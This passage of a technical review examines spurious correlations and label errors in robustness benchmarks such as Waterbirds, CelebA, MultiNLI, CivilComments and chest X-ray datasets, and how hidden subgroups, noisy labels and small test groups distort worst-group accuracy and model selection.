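This ranking agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Last Layer Ensemble does better than group DRO, but the figures differ widely. Li and colleagues found that Last Layer Ensemble was right on 90.8% of the images in which both features conflicted with the class, while Wang and Lu found only 72.1% for its worst group. The first figure averages over both classes and the second is the lowest of eight groups, and the networks and length of training also differed. Still, a gap of almost 19 points means that the near-complete success on UrbanCars in 2023 may depend on details of the setup.

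We also cannot tell from a higher worst-group accuracy whether suppressing one feature strengthens the other. Accuracy could rise because both features lost influence, or because one lost a lot and the other gained a little. Wang and Lu treat the background and the object as separate features, and each correction acts on only one of them unless the user supplies a mask that covers both. Evidence Reset needs such a mask for every test image, so someone still has to know which part of the image might mislead the network.

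## Audits of real datasets: what the labels leave out

Researchers added the spurious features to UrbanCars and Biased MNIST, so they knew what to look for. In a real dataset, somebody first has to find such features by inspecting the images, the labels or a model's mistakes. Counting is enough to show that an unlabeled feature correlates with the class, but not that a model relies on it, because models do not use many of the correlations in their training data.

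Researchers need an intervention to show that a model relies on a feature. The most direct intervention is to change the feature in an input, leave everything else the same, and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers can also retrain the model on data in which the feature no longer predicts the class, or suppress the part of the network that represents the feature. Lower accuracy on images without the feature is weaker evidence, because those images may be harder for other reasons. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a prediction can suggest which features to test, but they don't show what the model would predict without those features.

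### Wrong birds and unclear backgrounds in Waterbirds

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of photographs labelled by species. Errors in CUB's labels, or in the categories of the scene photographs used as backgrounds, carry over into the group labels.

*MaskTune* (2022), which introduces a training method that hides the parts of an image a model first relied on, reports two such problems. Some of the scene photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. Some land birds were also labelled "waterbird", which the paper attributes to similar species names. The researchers manually removed the pictures with extra birds and corrected the wrong labels.

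A more recent species list suggests how the wrong labels may have arisen. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled a new dataset on Waterbirds and published the land or water label they used for each of CUB's 200 species. They list three land birds as "water": the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are seabirds, which count as waterbirds under the definition in *Just Train Twice* (2021). A text search for "tern" that ignored word boundaries would produce these errors.

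Waterbirds may contain the same three errors. This is an inference, but it fits the remark about similar names. CUB has 11,788 images, or about 59 per species. If images of the three species are spread evenly across the dataset's splits, around 70 of the roughly 1,100 training images labelled "waterbird", or about 6%, would show land birds. The background labels would not reveal these errors.

CUB's own species labels also contain errors, and the paper introducing NABirds, another bird dataset, reported that about 4% of them were wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used the NABirds team's corrections to make a cleaned version of CUB, and dropped 119 images whose true species was not among CUB's 200. Most of these errors probably matter little for Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong gull species is still labeled a waterbird.

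The backgrounds are a less clear-cut problem. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) found that it is often hard to tell whether a scene shows land or water, as with a small pond that mostly reflects the trees around it. The researchers picked 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes by hand, then rotated, zoomed and brightened or darkened them to make 19,000 backgrounds. When they repeated their experiments with the original scenes, most of their conclusions held, but one method they compared was particularly sensitive to the unclear backgrounds. Similar images led Ghosal and Li to replace single group labels with probabilities.

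Errors like these can make a model look more dependent on the background than it is. Suppose a picture shows a sparrow pasted onto an ocean scene that already had gulls. A model that answers "waterbird" counts as misled by the water, although it may have recognised the gulls.

*MaskTune* reports that ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on the corrected dataset reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for the original. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected dataset, 8.5 points above ordinary training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found an advantage of 27.7 points with tuned settings. Differences in training may account for part of the change, because the 60% comes from the earlier paper and not from a new run on the uncorrected images.

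Models still rely on the background when the pictures are clean. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) rebuilt Waterbirds using only background scenes without birds. In each of several trained image networks, the researchers then chose the ten components most associated with location but not with the kind of bird, and replaced their outputs with the average over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every network, and average accuracy across the groups rose too, so the networks must have been using the location information.

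### Errors in CelebA's labels

CelebA's attribute labels come from people, so their accuracy depends on how well people can agree. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* tested this in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen images for all forty attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicates, where the same photograph of a face was stored twice with small edits and both copies should have the same labels. Finally, for each of the twelve attributes that annotators could label most consistently, two people checked at least 500 images with each original value.

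The table gives the first two results for the attributes that matter most here.

| Attribute | Annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 images | Labels differed, out of 5,068 duplicate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Young | 169 | 190 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 |

Only twelve attributes reached at least 95% agreement. For high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, the annotators agreed about as often as if they had flipped coins. *MAAD-Face* (2020), an earlier check of face datasets, put the overall accuracy of CelebA's attribute labels at 85%.

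In the usual benchmark, the attribute label (gender) is more reliable than the class label (blond hair). The annotators disagreed about blond hair in one image out of ten, but rarely about gender. No precise line separates blond from light brown hair, and an error in the hair label puts an image in the wrong group, just as an error in the gender label does.

The auditors judged the male attribute to be wrong in 4.2% of 500 images labelled male, compared with 0.2% of 563 images labelled not male. Even this small error rate could matter a great deal for blond men, the rarest group. About 68,300 training images are labelled male, so at that rate around 2,900 of them would show women. If 24% of these women were blond, like the other women in the training set, then about 700 of the 1,387 images labelled as blond men, or half the group, would show women.

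That estimate is based on 21 wrong labels, and the duplicates suggest it is too high. If errors in the male attribute occurred independently in each copy, this error rate should have produced nearly 190 contradictory pairs, but there were 12. Perhaps the original labellers misjudged the same face in the same way each time. However, the auditors looked only at cropped faces, so some of the mistakes may be theirs.

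Errors in the other 38 columns matter to anyone who wants to use those columns to search for more spurious features. Baldness is an extreme case. Only 0.4% of the images labelled not bald were wrong, but 43.4% of those labelled bald were, so a group defined by the bald label would include many people with hair.

### Attributes that correlate with blond hair

Nearly all the blond people in CelebA are women, so anything more common among the women than among the men, such as lipstick or heavy makeup, is likely to predict blond hair too. The standard groups record only gender. If makeup also predicts blond hair among women, a classifier could satisfy group DRO and still use makeup to tell blond women from other women.

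Whether a face classifier uses such an attribute is a separate matter, and Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, developed a test for it. They start with one classifier, for example for pointy noses, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The test has three steps:

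1. Compress an image that the classifier considers positive.
2. Shift the compressed numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's output, usually until it has fallen by 0.6, and reconstruct the image.
3. Run the altered image through classifiers for other attributes and see whether their outputs change too.

If removing whatever made the nose look pointy also makes the face look less like a smiling one to the other classifier, the two classifiers share features. Cohen and colleagues measure this by the relative change,

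$$\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)}$$

where f_b is the classifier used to alter the image, f₁ is another classifier, x is the reconstructed original and x′ is the altered version. A value of 1 means that the two outputs move together, and 0 means that the second does not respond.

They averaged the relative change over 400 images per attribute and compared it with the correlations in the training labels. The labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but the relative change was low, so the classifier did not seem to use the correlation. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but the relative change was high. Counting labels would have flagged a correlation that the model did not use and missed one that it had created.

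To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a smiling classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier. In their example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They also applied the measure to models trained with group DRO and Just Train Twice and detected less reliance on spurious features.

There are reasons to be cautious about the pointy-nose result. The forty classifiers share one network and differ only in the last layer, so they are more likely to share features than separately trained models would be. Pointy noses are also among the attributes that people label almost at random, so a classifier trained on those labels may learn whatever else the labellers responded to, such as the general impression of a face. Finally, the images come from an autoencoder, which may not be able to change the nose without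 slightly changing the mouth.

### Shortcuts in MultiNLI besides negation

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* is the source of the four negation words in MultiNLI's group labels. It also reports how well a simple text classifier could predict the label from the whole second sentence of each pair, without seeing the first. Nobody can know whether the second sentence follows from the first without reading both, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common class, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right on about 53% of the MultiNLI test pairs, and on 67% for SNLI, an older dataset made in a similar way.

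That experiment proves that the second sentence contains clues to the class, but not that a model given both sentences depends on them. The same researchers split the test pairs by whether the simple classifier got them right, and models given both sentences did much worse on the pairs it got wrong. This suggests that those models rely on the clues, but pairs without giveaway words may also be harder to understand.

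Word overlap is a different shortcut because it depends on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MultiNLI training set for pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. A model could therefore do well on such pairs by always answering "entailed".

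To test whether models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, McCoy and colleagues used templates to write sentence pairs in which the words overlap but the meaning differs. For instance, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". BERT had an accuracy of about 84% on MultiNLI's own test pairs, but on the template pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, it was right less than one time in five, when guessing would be right half the time. Because the templates keep the overlap and remove the entailment, this test is much closer to an intervention than comparing easy and hard pairs. Models did far better when similar examples were added to the training data, so the network could learn the distinction, but the original data rarely required it.

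The pair about the nurse and the pilot contains no negation word, so the standard labels put it in one of the groups that hold most neutral and contradictory pairs. Those groups contain tens of thousands of examples, so the few hundred with full overlap barely affect their average loss.

### Identities that CivilComments merges or omits

The gaps in CivilComments come mostly from which categories the benchmark kept. Jigsaw's raters could mark 24 identities, including Asian and Latino people and several kinds of disability. The WILDS version computes its score from eight categories, which leave out these identities and merge Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist people, among others, into "other religions". A model could treat every mention of a disability as toxic, and none of the sixteen group accuracies would show it directly.

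The labels also record only who a comment is about. They omit the writer's dialect, which predicted abuse labels in the tweets that Zhou and colleagues studied, and whether the comment defends or attacks the group it mentions. Most comments in the full collection have no identity labels, so anyone using a training method that requires groups has to discard those comments or guess their groups.

Testing for reliance is easier with text than with photographs, because a researcher can swap one word. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, filled fixed sentence templates with different identity terms and compared a toxicity model's scores. If "I am a gay man" gets a much higher score than the same sentence with a different identity, the term caused the difference. They trained their model on Wikipedia comments, so the result does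 not carry over to models trained on CivilComments, but researchers can run the same test on those models, even for identities that nobody labelled. The test covers only the terms on its list, so it misses reliance on "deaf" or "Latino" if nobody thinks to include them.

### Finding features without a list

Most of the audits of the four benchmarks looked for features that the researchers already suspected. Other researchers have looked for features that nobody had thought of, usually by studying where a model's accuracy drops.

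Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, noticed a watermark in Chinese characters on many "carton" training images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many image networks. They put a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell by about 27 points overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. Since the watermark was the only change, the rise on cartons shows that the network relied on it. The overall fall would not be enough to show this, because the watermark could have lowered accuracy just by covering parts of the objects.

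Automatic searches test many candidate attributes at once. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) compared the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on ImageNet images with and without each attribute. For each class, the search returned the five attributes with the largest accuracy gap, and the researchers inspected the top ones from all the classes. Several were previously unknown, such as a baby's face for the class "baby pacifier".

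A gap in accuracy between images with and without a feature suggests that a model relies on that feature, but the gap can have other causes. For example, a model may miss pacifiers photographed without a baby because they are lying on cluttered tables, far from the camera. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) shows another way gaps can mislead. It sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show common spurious cues, then compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse on the images with the strongest cues, the opposite of what one would expect.

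In some classes, models are less accurate on images with strong spurious cues, largely because of the class labels. ImageNet gives each image one label even if it shows several objects, and a spurious cue for one class is often an object with its own class. Images with stronger cues are more likely to show both objects, and the model may then name the one that the label leaves out. In classes where accuracy was more than 20 points lower on images with strong cues, 42% of those images contained several objects, according to a corrected set of labels. In the five classes where this reversed gap was largest, only 8% of the images with weak cues contained more than one object. *Spuriosity Rankings* therefore uses a reversed gap as a warning that labels may be wrong.

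Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar examples, or slices, on which a model makes many mistakes, and they do not need named attributes to do so. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each image into numbers with a network such as CLIP, then clusters the images using these numbers, the images' classes and the model's predictions. The images in a cluster tend to look alike and to be misclassified in the same way. Because CLIP represents text in the same form, the method can search for a phrase that describes each cluster.

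The Domino paper tests its method on models with planted weaknesses in 1,235 settings, covering natural images, medical images and time series. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed almost two thirds of the slices known to exist, an empty search result is poor evidence that a dataset's labels are complete.

Keyword-based methods describe a classifier's errors in words from the start. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024) use a captioning model to describe the images that a classifier gets wrong, and collect the words that recur. They then use CLIP to check that each word fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. The method recovered the known problems with gender in CelebA and backgrounds in Waterbirds, and pointed to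 a link between bees and flowers in ImageNet. It can find only what a caption mentions, so it would be more likely to catch a flower than a faint watermark or the texture of a scanner's images.

All these searches produce hypotheses. Someone still has to remove the flower or add the watermark to test whether it affects the prediction.

### Errors of vision-language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to models that answer questions about images. These models learn from huge collections of images and text that have no group labels, so researchers usually have to start from the models' mistakes.

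*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) began with wrong answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to questions about real photographs. People and models picked out the errors that a spurious feature might have caused, and the researchers used synthetic images to test whether it had. The resulting benchmark covers 124 kinds of spurious correlation, and the best model's accuracy on it was 37.9%.

The synthetic images repeat the suspected feature in new scenes, so they are stronger evidence that models rely on it than a list of errors would be. The low score is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose questions that a leading model of the time had failed on. Newer models may also do better.

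*SpurLens* (2025) automates more of the search. A language model suggests objects that might appear alongside the target object, an object detector ranks photographs by whether they contain the suggested objects, and the researchers compare the tested model's accuracy on the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. They also tried Waterbirds, but cautioned that the tested models had not been trained on its images and might make mistakes simply because birds pasted onto scenes look odd.

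All the models still had significant accuracy gaps related to the background. The images' odd appearance is unlikely to explain these gaps fully, because the birds are pasted in all four groups. The models were not trained on the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, so they probably learned to link water with waterbirds from ordinary photographs.

Wang and colleagues studied knowledge editing, which corrects particular answers of a trained model without retraining it from scratch, and used real photographs from CUB instead of composites. They collected 500 photographs for which a model had given the wrong habitat for the bird, "land" or "water", and applied the corrections one after another. They then tested each edited model on other photographs of the same species. A second vision-language model had labelled the backgrounds by answering whether any water was visible, so the group labels include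 any mistakes it made.

The table shows how many corrections fell into each group and the accuracy on the new photographs after three kinds of editing. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, LiveEdit adjusts its internal values, and VICE, the paper's own method, stores the corrections separately and adds the relevant one to the question.

| | Waterbird, water visible | Waterbird, no water | Landbird, water visible | Landbird, no water |
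|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 18 | 190 | 107 | 185 |
| Accuracy, fine-tuning | 60.9% | 80.6% | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, LiveEdit | 84.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy, VICE | 88.7% | 94.6% | 96.2% | 93.7% |

After fine-tuning, the model did worst on waterbirds with water behind them, which is normally the easiest combination. It may have learned that water indicates a landbird, because "land" was the right answer for 107 of the 125 photographs with visible water in the corrections. LiveEdit used the same corrections but did worst on landbirds near water, as in ordinary Waterbirds experiments. The two methods responded to the same correlation in opposite ways, which could not have been predicted from the counts alone.

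These comparisons are still between different photographs, and a bird on open water may be further from the camera than one on a branch. Wang and colleagues therefore also blacked out everything but the bird. Overall accuracy rose from 85.2% to 87.8% after fine-tuning and from 83.8% to 92.4% with LiveEdit, which shows that the background had been causing mistakes. With VICE, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.0%, perhaps because the background had provided useful information, or because images with a blank background are unlike those the model was trained on.

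### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

In medical imaging datasets, a class such as "abnormal" or "collapsed lung" can combine several kinds of case, and a good average may hide a poor result on one of them. That unlabelled subgroup can include the patients who most need a correct diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

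Three methods can help find subgroups that a dataset's labels leave out. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. An auditor can look for patterns in the model's errors. An algorithm can cluster the images, and a person can then check what the images in each cluster have in common. An expert's list will include the subgroups that matter medically but may miss one that only affects the model. Studying errors reveals only the patterns that the auditor is able to see.

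One example concerns pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist checked all the positive cases in the test set of a large public collection and found drains in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for those without. The model was therefore worse at finding patients who had not yet been treated, whose diagnosis is most urgent.

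The difference is consistent with a model that detects drains instead of pneumothorax, but it doesn't prove this, because doctors may leave a small pneumothorax untreated, and a small one is harder to see.

Chest drains were also involved in the case that Alloula and colleagues later recreated, in which models diagnosed men and women with different accuracy. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, varied the proportion of women in the training data of two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. Balancing the sexes did not remove the differences in accuracy, and neither did cropping the breasts out of the images to test whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs. The models diagnosed one sex better in some datasets and the other sex better in others, which a biological cause would not easily explain.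 The researchers concluded that something specific to the datasets was responsible, but did not identify it.

The negative result from cropping ruled out one plausible explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) then used slice discovery to search for others. The slices on which the models failed pointed to chest drains in the diagnosis of pneumothorax, and to heart monitor (ECG) wires in the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. These devices appeared at different rates in images of men and women.

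The main evidence that the devices caused the gap is that the gap disappeared when the test data had equal proportions of devices. But this test only changes which X-rays are counted, so patients with and without a drain may still differ in how ill they are. Alloula and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in their pacemaker experiment because they changed the correlation in the training data.

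Hospital X-rays contain many marks besides drains and wires. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) examined a collection of X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia, and saw a lot of text, markers and medical equipment in the corners. Heatmaps showed that a ResNet-18 mostly responded to the corners, especially where there was text.

They then placed a small network in front of the classifier and trained it to find and paint over the small details the classifier depended on. This worked well in tests with artificial clues. When a coloured dot in each training image revealed its class, the classifier's accuracy on images without dots was 28.5%, and adding the network raised it to 70.5%. Training without any dots gave an accuracy of 75.1%.

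On the X-rays, the network painted over text and markers, and the heatmaps shifted towards the lungs. But Müller and colleagues had no X-rays known to be free of such clues, so they could not measure whether the diagnoses had become more accurate. The X-ray results also lack the evidence of reliance that the dots provide. Comparing the classifier's diagnoses before and after painting over the text in the same X-ray would help to provide that evidence and would not require group labels.

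## How incomplete labels distort worst-group accuracy

If a dataset has no label for chest drains, worst-group accuracy averages over patients with and without drains. Wrong labels and small test groups also change the score, though not always in the same direction.

### Averages over hidden subgroups

Suppose a labelled group g contains several subgroups s, such as images with and without a certain object. The group's accuracy is the weighted mean of its subgroups' accuracies:

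$$\mathrm{Acc}(g)=\sum_s w_{s\mid g}\,\mathrm{Acc}(g,s)$$

A group's accuracy is the mean of its subgroups' accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of the group's test images, so it cannot be lower than the accuracy of the worst subgroup. Splitting groups further can therefore lower worst-group accuracy but cannot raise it. Replacing one attribute with another can raise it, however, because the new groups may mix easy and hard examples that the old groups kept apart.

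In an invented example, two bird classifiers are tested on a dataset with no label for an object in the pictures. Each classifier's accuracy is the same in every labelled group, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the object matches the class | 98% | 92% |
| Accuracy where it conflicts with the class | 30% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy if the object matches in 95% of every labelled group | 94.6% | 91.4% |
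| Worst-group accuracy if the object matches in 50% of every labelled group | 64% | 86% |

Model A appears three points better on a test set with the 95% correlation, although it misclassifies 70% of the images with a conflicting object. On a test set balanced on the object, it scores 64%, but its accuracy on its worst subgroup is still 30%.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) points out that a hidden subgroup's share of the data can also change between training and testing while the class proportions stay the same. Model A's score could then drop by 30 points even though neither the model nor the labelled groups changed.

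The UrbanCars results of Li and colleagues show the same effect in a trained network. Group DRO with background labels made the model less accurate than ordinary training did on images where only the object conflicts with the class. A test set that recorded only the background and kept the training set's 95% correlation between object and class would have hidden this drop. On that test set, accuracy on images with a conflicting background, averaged over the two classes, would have been 79.6% after ordinary training and 89.2% after group DRO.

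### Errors in the test labels

Wrong attribute labels usually make the worst group look better than it is. If the true accuracy on a minority group is 60%, but 20% of the images with its label really belong to a majority group with 95% accuracy, the measured value is

$$0.8\times 60\%+0.2\times 95\%=67\%$$

The same errors make improvements look smaller. If a new method raises the true accuracy from 60% to 80%, the measured value rises from 67% to 83%, a gain of 16 points instead of 20.

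A low score also limits how common such errors can be. The audit of CelebA's male label implied that about half of the training images labelled as blond men might show women. Yet in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a model trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 37.8% of the test images labelled as blond men. If that model classified 90% of any mislabelled women correctly, those women could make up at most 42% of the group, even if it got every real blond man wrong. Unless the test labels are much more accurate than the training labels, the estimate of one half is too high.

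Errors in the class label have the opposite effect and can make worst-group accuracy too low, because correct predictions count as mistakes. Suppose the Waterbirds labels treat meadowlarks and two other land birds as waterbirds, and these species make up 6% of the test images labelled as waterbirds on land. A model that recognised every bird correctly would score only 94% on that group.

Collecting more test data does not remove the effect of wrong labels. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated measurements of a model's error rate when group membership was uncertain. Larger samples reduced the random error but left the systematic error from the uncertain labels unchanged. According to the paper, however, random error will probably be the larger problem for groups that make up less than 1% of the data.

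### How few images determine the score

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the group with the fewest training images also has few validation or test images. *SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) list the same counts. The last two columns give the margin of a 95% confidence interval for a model with 90% accuracy on the group.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Margin, validation | Margin, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
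| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | ±5.1 points | ±2.3 points |
| Blond men in CelebA | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points |

For the 180 blond men in the test set, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{180}}\approx 0.044$$

This group has 180 test images, so a two-point lead comes from fewer than four of them. Two methods tested on the same images tend to misclassify the same ones, so the difference between them is somewhat more reliable than their separate margins of error would suggest. Retraining with new random seeds does not reduce the margin of error, because every run uses the same test images.

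The two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, have larger test sets. If the rarest group in each is as common in the test data as in the training data, it would have about 900 test examples in MultiNLI and about 490 in CivilComments, based on the dataset sizes that Yang and colleagues give.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the usual formula for the margin also understates the uncertainty when a group is small and its measured rate is close to 0 or 1. This hardly matters with 180 images and 90% accuracy. But if a model classifies all 20 images of a group correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do this about one time in eight.

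Coarse labels are hard to fix by adding more attributes because the resulting groups are often small. If a newly labelled attribute occurs in 5% of the blond men in CelebA's test set, the new group has nine images, and misclassifying one lowers the group's accuracy by 11 percentage points. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that almost half of the groups formed by combining attributes in diabetes data had fewer than 25 examples.

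### The lowest of several noisy scores

The lowest measured group accuracy tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy, even if each group's measurement is right on average, because the lowest score often comes from a group whose test sample happened to include more of the model's errors than expected. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of four groups, and each group has 180 test images. Its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 87.7%. With 16 such groups, it would average about 86%.

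Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, express this as a formula. If the accuracies of G groups vary independently around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, they put the expected minimum at

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln G}$$

This is an approximation for large numbers of normally distributed scores. For four groups, it gives a drop of 1.67σ, while the exact value is 1.03σ.

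The size of this bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. After ordinary training on CelebA, blond men do so much worse than the other groups that they almost always determine the minimum, and the bias is close to zero. The bias is largest for a method that brings all groups to the same accuracy. Noise in the test data can therefore make a successful method look slightly worse than it is.

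Measures of the difference between groups have a similar problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between the highest and lowest score, and found that all six exaggerate the true differences. For the variance across K groups, they derived the size of the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

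where σₖ is the standard error of group k's score. Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the variance. Lum and colleagues also wanted confidence intervals, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling adds noise of its own, so the intervals need a second correction. In simulations with groups that really differed, 95% intervals without any correction contained the true variance only 10% to 15% of the time. With both corrections, they contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

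In a test on American census data, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 appeared to detect high earners at different rates depending on their race and age. After applying their corrections, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that the rates were equal. They correct the variance but do not give a correction for the minimum.

### Choosing a model with the same labels

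Researchers usually train a method with several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They often use the same score to decide when to stop training. They do this even for many methods that train without group labels. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to pick the final version of every method it compared.

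The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy on validation data differed between the best and worst settings of its method by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars, although several settings came close to the best.

Some methods also use the validation labels for training. *ProME* (2026) first trains a network without group labels, then retrains its last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining on validation data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy by 18.68 points. On CelebA, whose training set has far more examples of its rarest group, the gain was 1.83 points.

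Selection by worst-group score has a guarantee, which *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives in three steps. Let L be a model's true loss on its worst labelled group, V the value measured on the validation set, and ε the largest error in that measurement. The chosen model has the lowest V, so for any other candidate,

$$L(\text{chosen})\le V(\text{chosen})+\varepsilon\le V(\text{other})+\varepsilon\le L(\text{other})+2\varepsilon$$

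The chosen model's loss is therefore at most 2ε higher than the best candidate's. If the loss is the error rate and ε is 4.4 points, as it might be for CelebA's 182 blond men, the chosen model's error rate could be almost nine points higher.

A larger validation set makes ε smaller, but the guarantee covers only the labelled groups. In the invented example, even an unlimited validation set with the 95% correlation would lead to choosing model A over model B, although model A is 50 points less accurate on images with a conflicting object. If the training and test sets lack the same label, training does nothing specific to prevent this failure, and the final score doesn't show it.

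### When the worst group is too noisy to choose by

*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared two ways of choosing settings in a simulation where the lowest total loss and the lowest worst-group loss required different models. With 26,000 training points, choosing by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance. With 260 points, it became unreliable, and for one method it led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss. Zhang et al. recommend choosing by total loss when data are scarce.

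Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging accuracy over the three worst groups as a compromise. They made their datasets by redrawing photographs in different artistic styles and pairing each class mostly with one style. Eight classes and eight styles make 64 groups. They trained models on data subsampled to equal group sizes, then chose the settings by three different criteria.

Choosing models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups gave an average test worst-group accuracy of 47.3% over six datasets, compared with 43.3% for the standard criterion, accuracy on the single worst group. Most of this gain came from two of the datasets. The standard criterion had no advantage over choosing by ordinary average accuracy, which gave 43.8%. With 16 groups, the three-group average beat the single worst group in only three of the six datasets.

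### Changing the proportions used for tuning

Worst-group accuracy is only one way of weighting the validation groups. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the choice matters with a score that can favour common or rare groups:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where p_g is group g's share of the data. If α is 1, the groups count in proportion to their size, so blond men make up 0.9% of the score on CelebA. If α is 0, all four groups count equally. At α = −1, blond men account for about 91% of the score, and at α = 2 for only 0.02%.

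For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine models, one for each combination of three learning rates and three strengths of penalty on large parameters. They then chose the best of the nine at each of seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied a lot with α, while the average over the other three groups varied less. The variation was largest for upweighting small groups, group DRO and RUBi, and smallest for invariant risk minimisation and Learning not to Learn, which had gained nothing from the gender labels.

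Learning from Failure, which needs no group labels for training, was also sensitive to how strongly its first network was biased. With the published setting, it reached 86% accuracy on blond men but did poorly on the other groups. A weaker setting gave the best accuracy over all four groups, and finding it required validation data with group labels.

On Biased MNIST, the methods worked only with certain settings, and other settings reduced accuracy on both common and rare groups. All the methods, including group DRO, did best with the same high learning rate and weak penalty.

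These tests used a single run for each model on CelebA. They also changed the weights of correctly labelled groups, so they do not directly measure what happens when an attribute has no labels. But without those labels, the groups that the attribute defines count in proportion to their size. This is like choosing a model at α = 1, where the rarest combinations have almost no influence.

### Choosing a model without group labels

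Yang and colleagues looked for a selection rule that needs only class labels. They compared several rules for deciding when to stop training, in a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets with more than 10,000 trained models. Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the classes, was the best rule on average. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point.

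| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Highest AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

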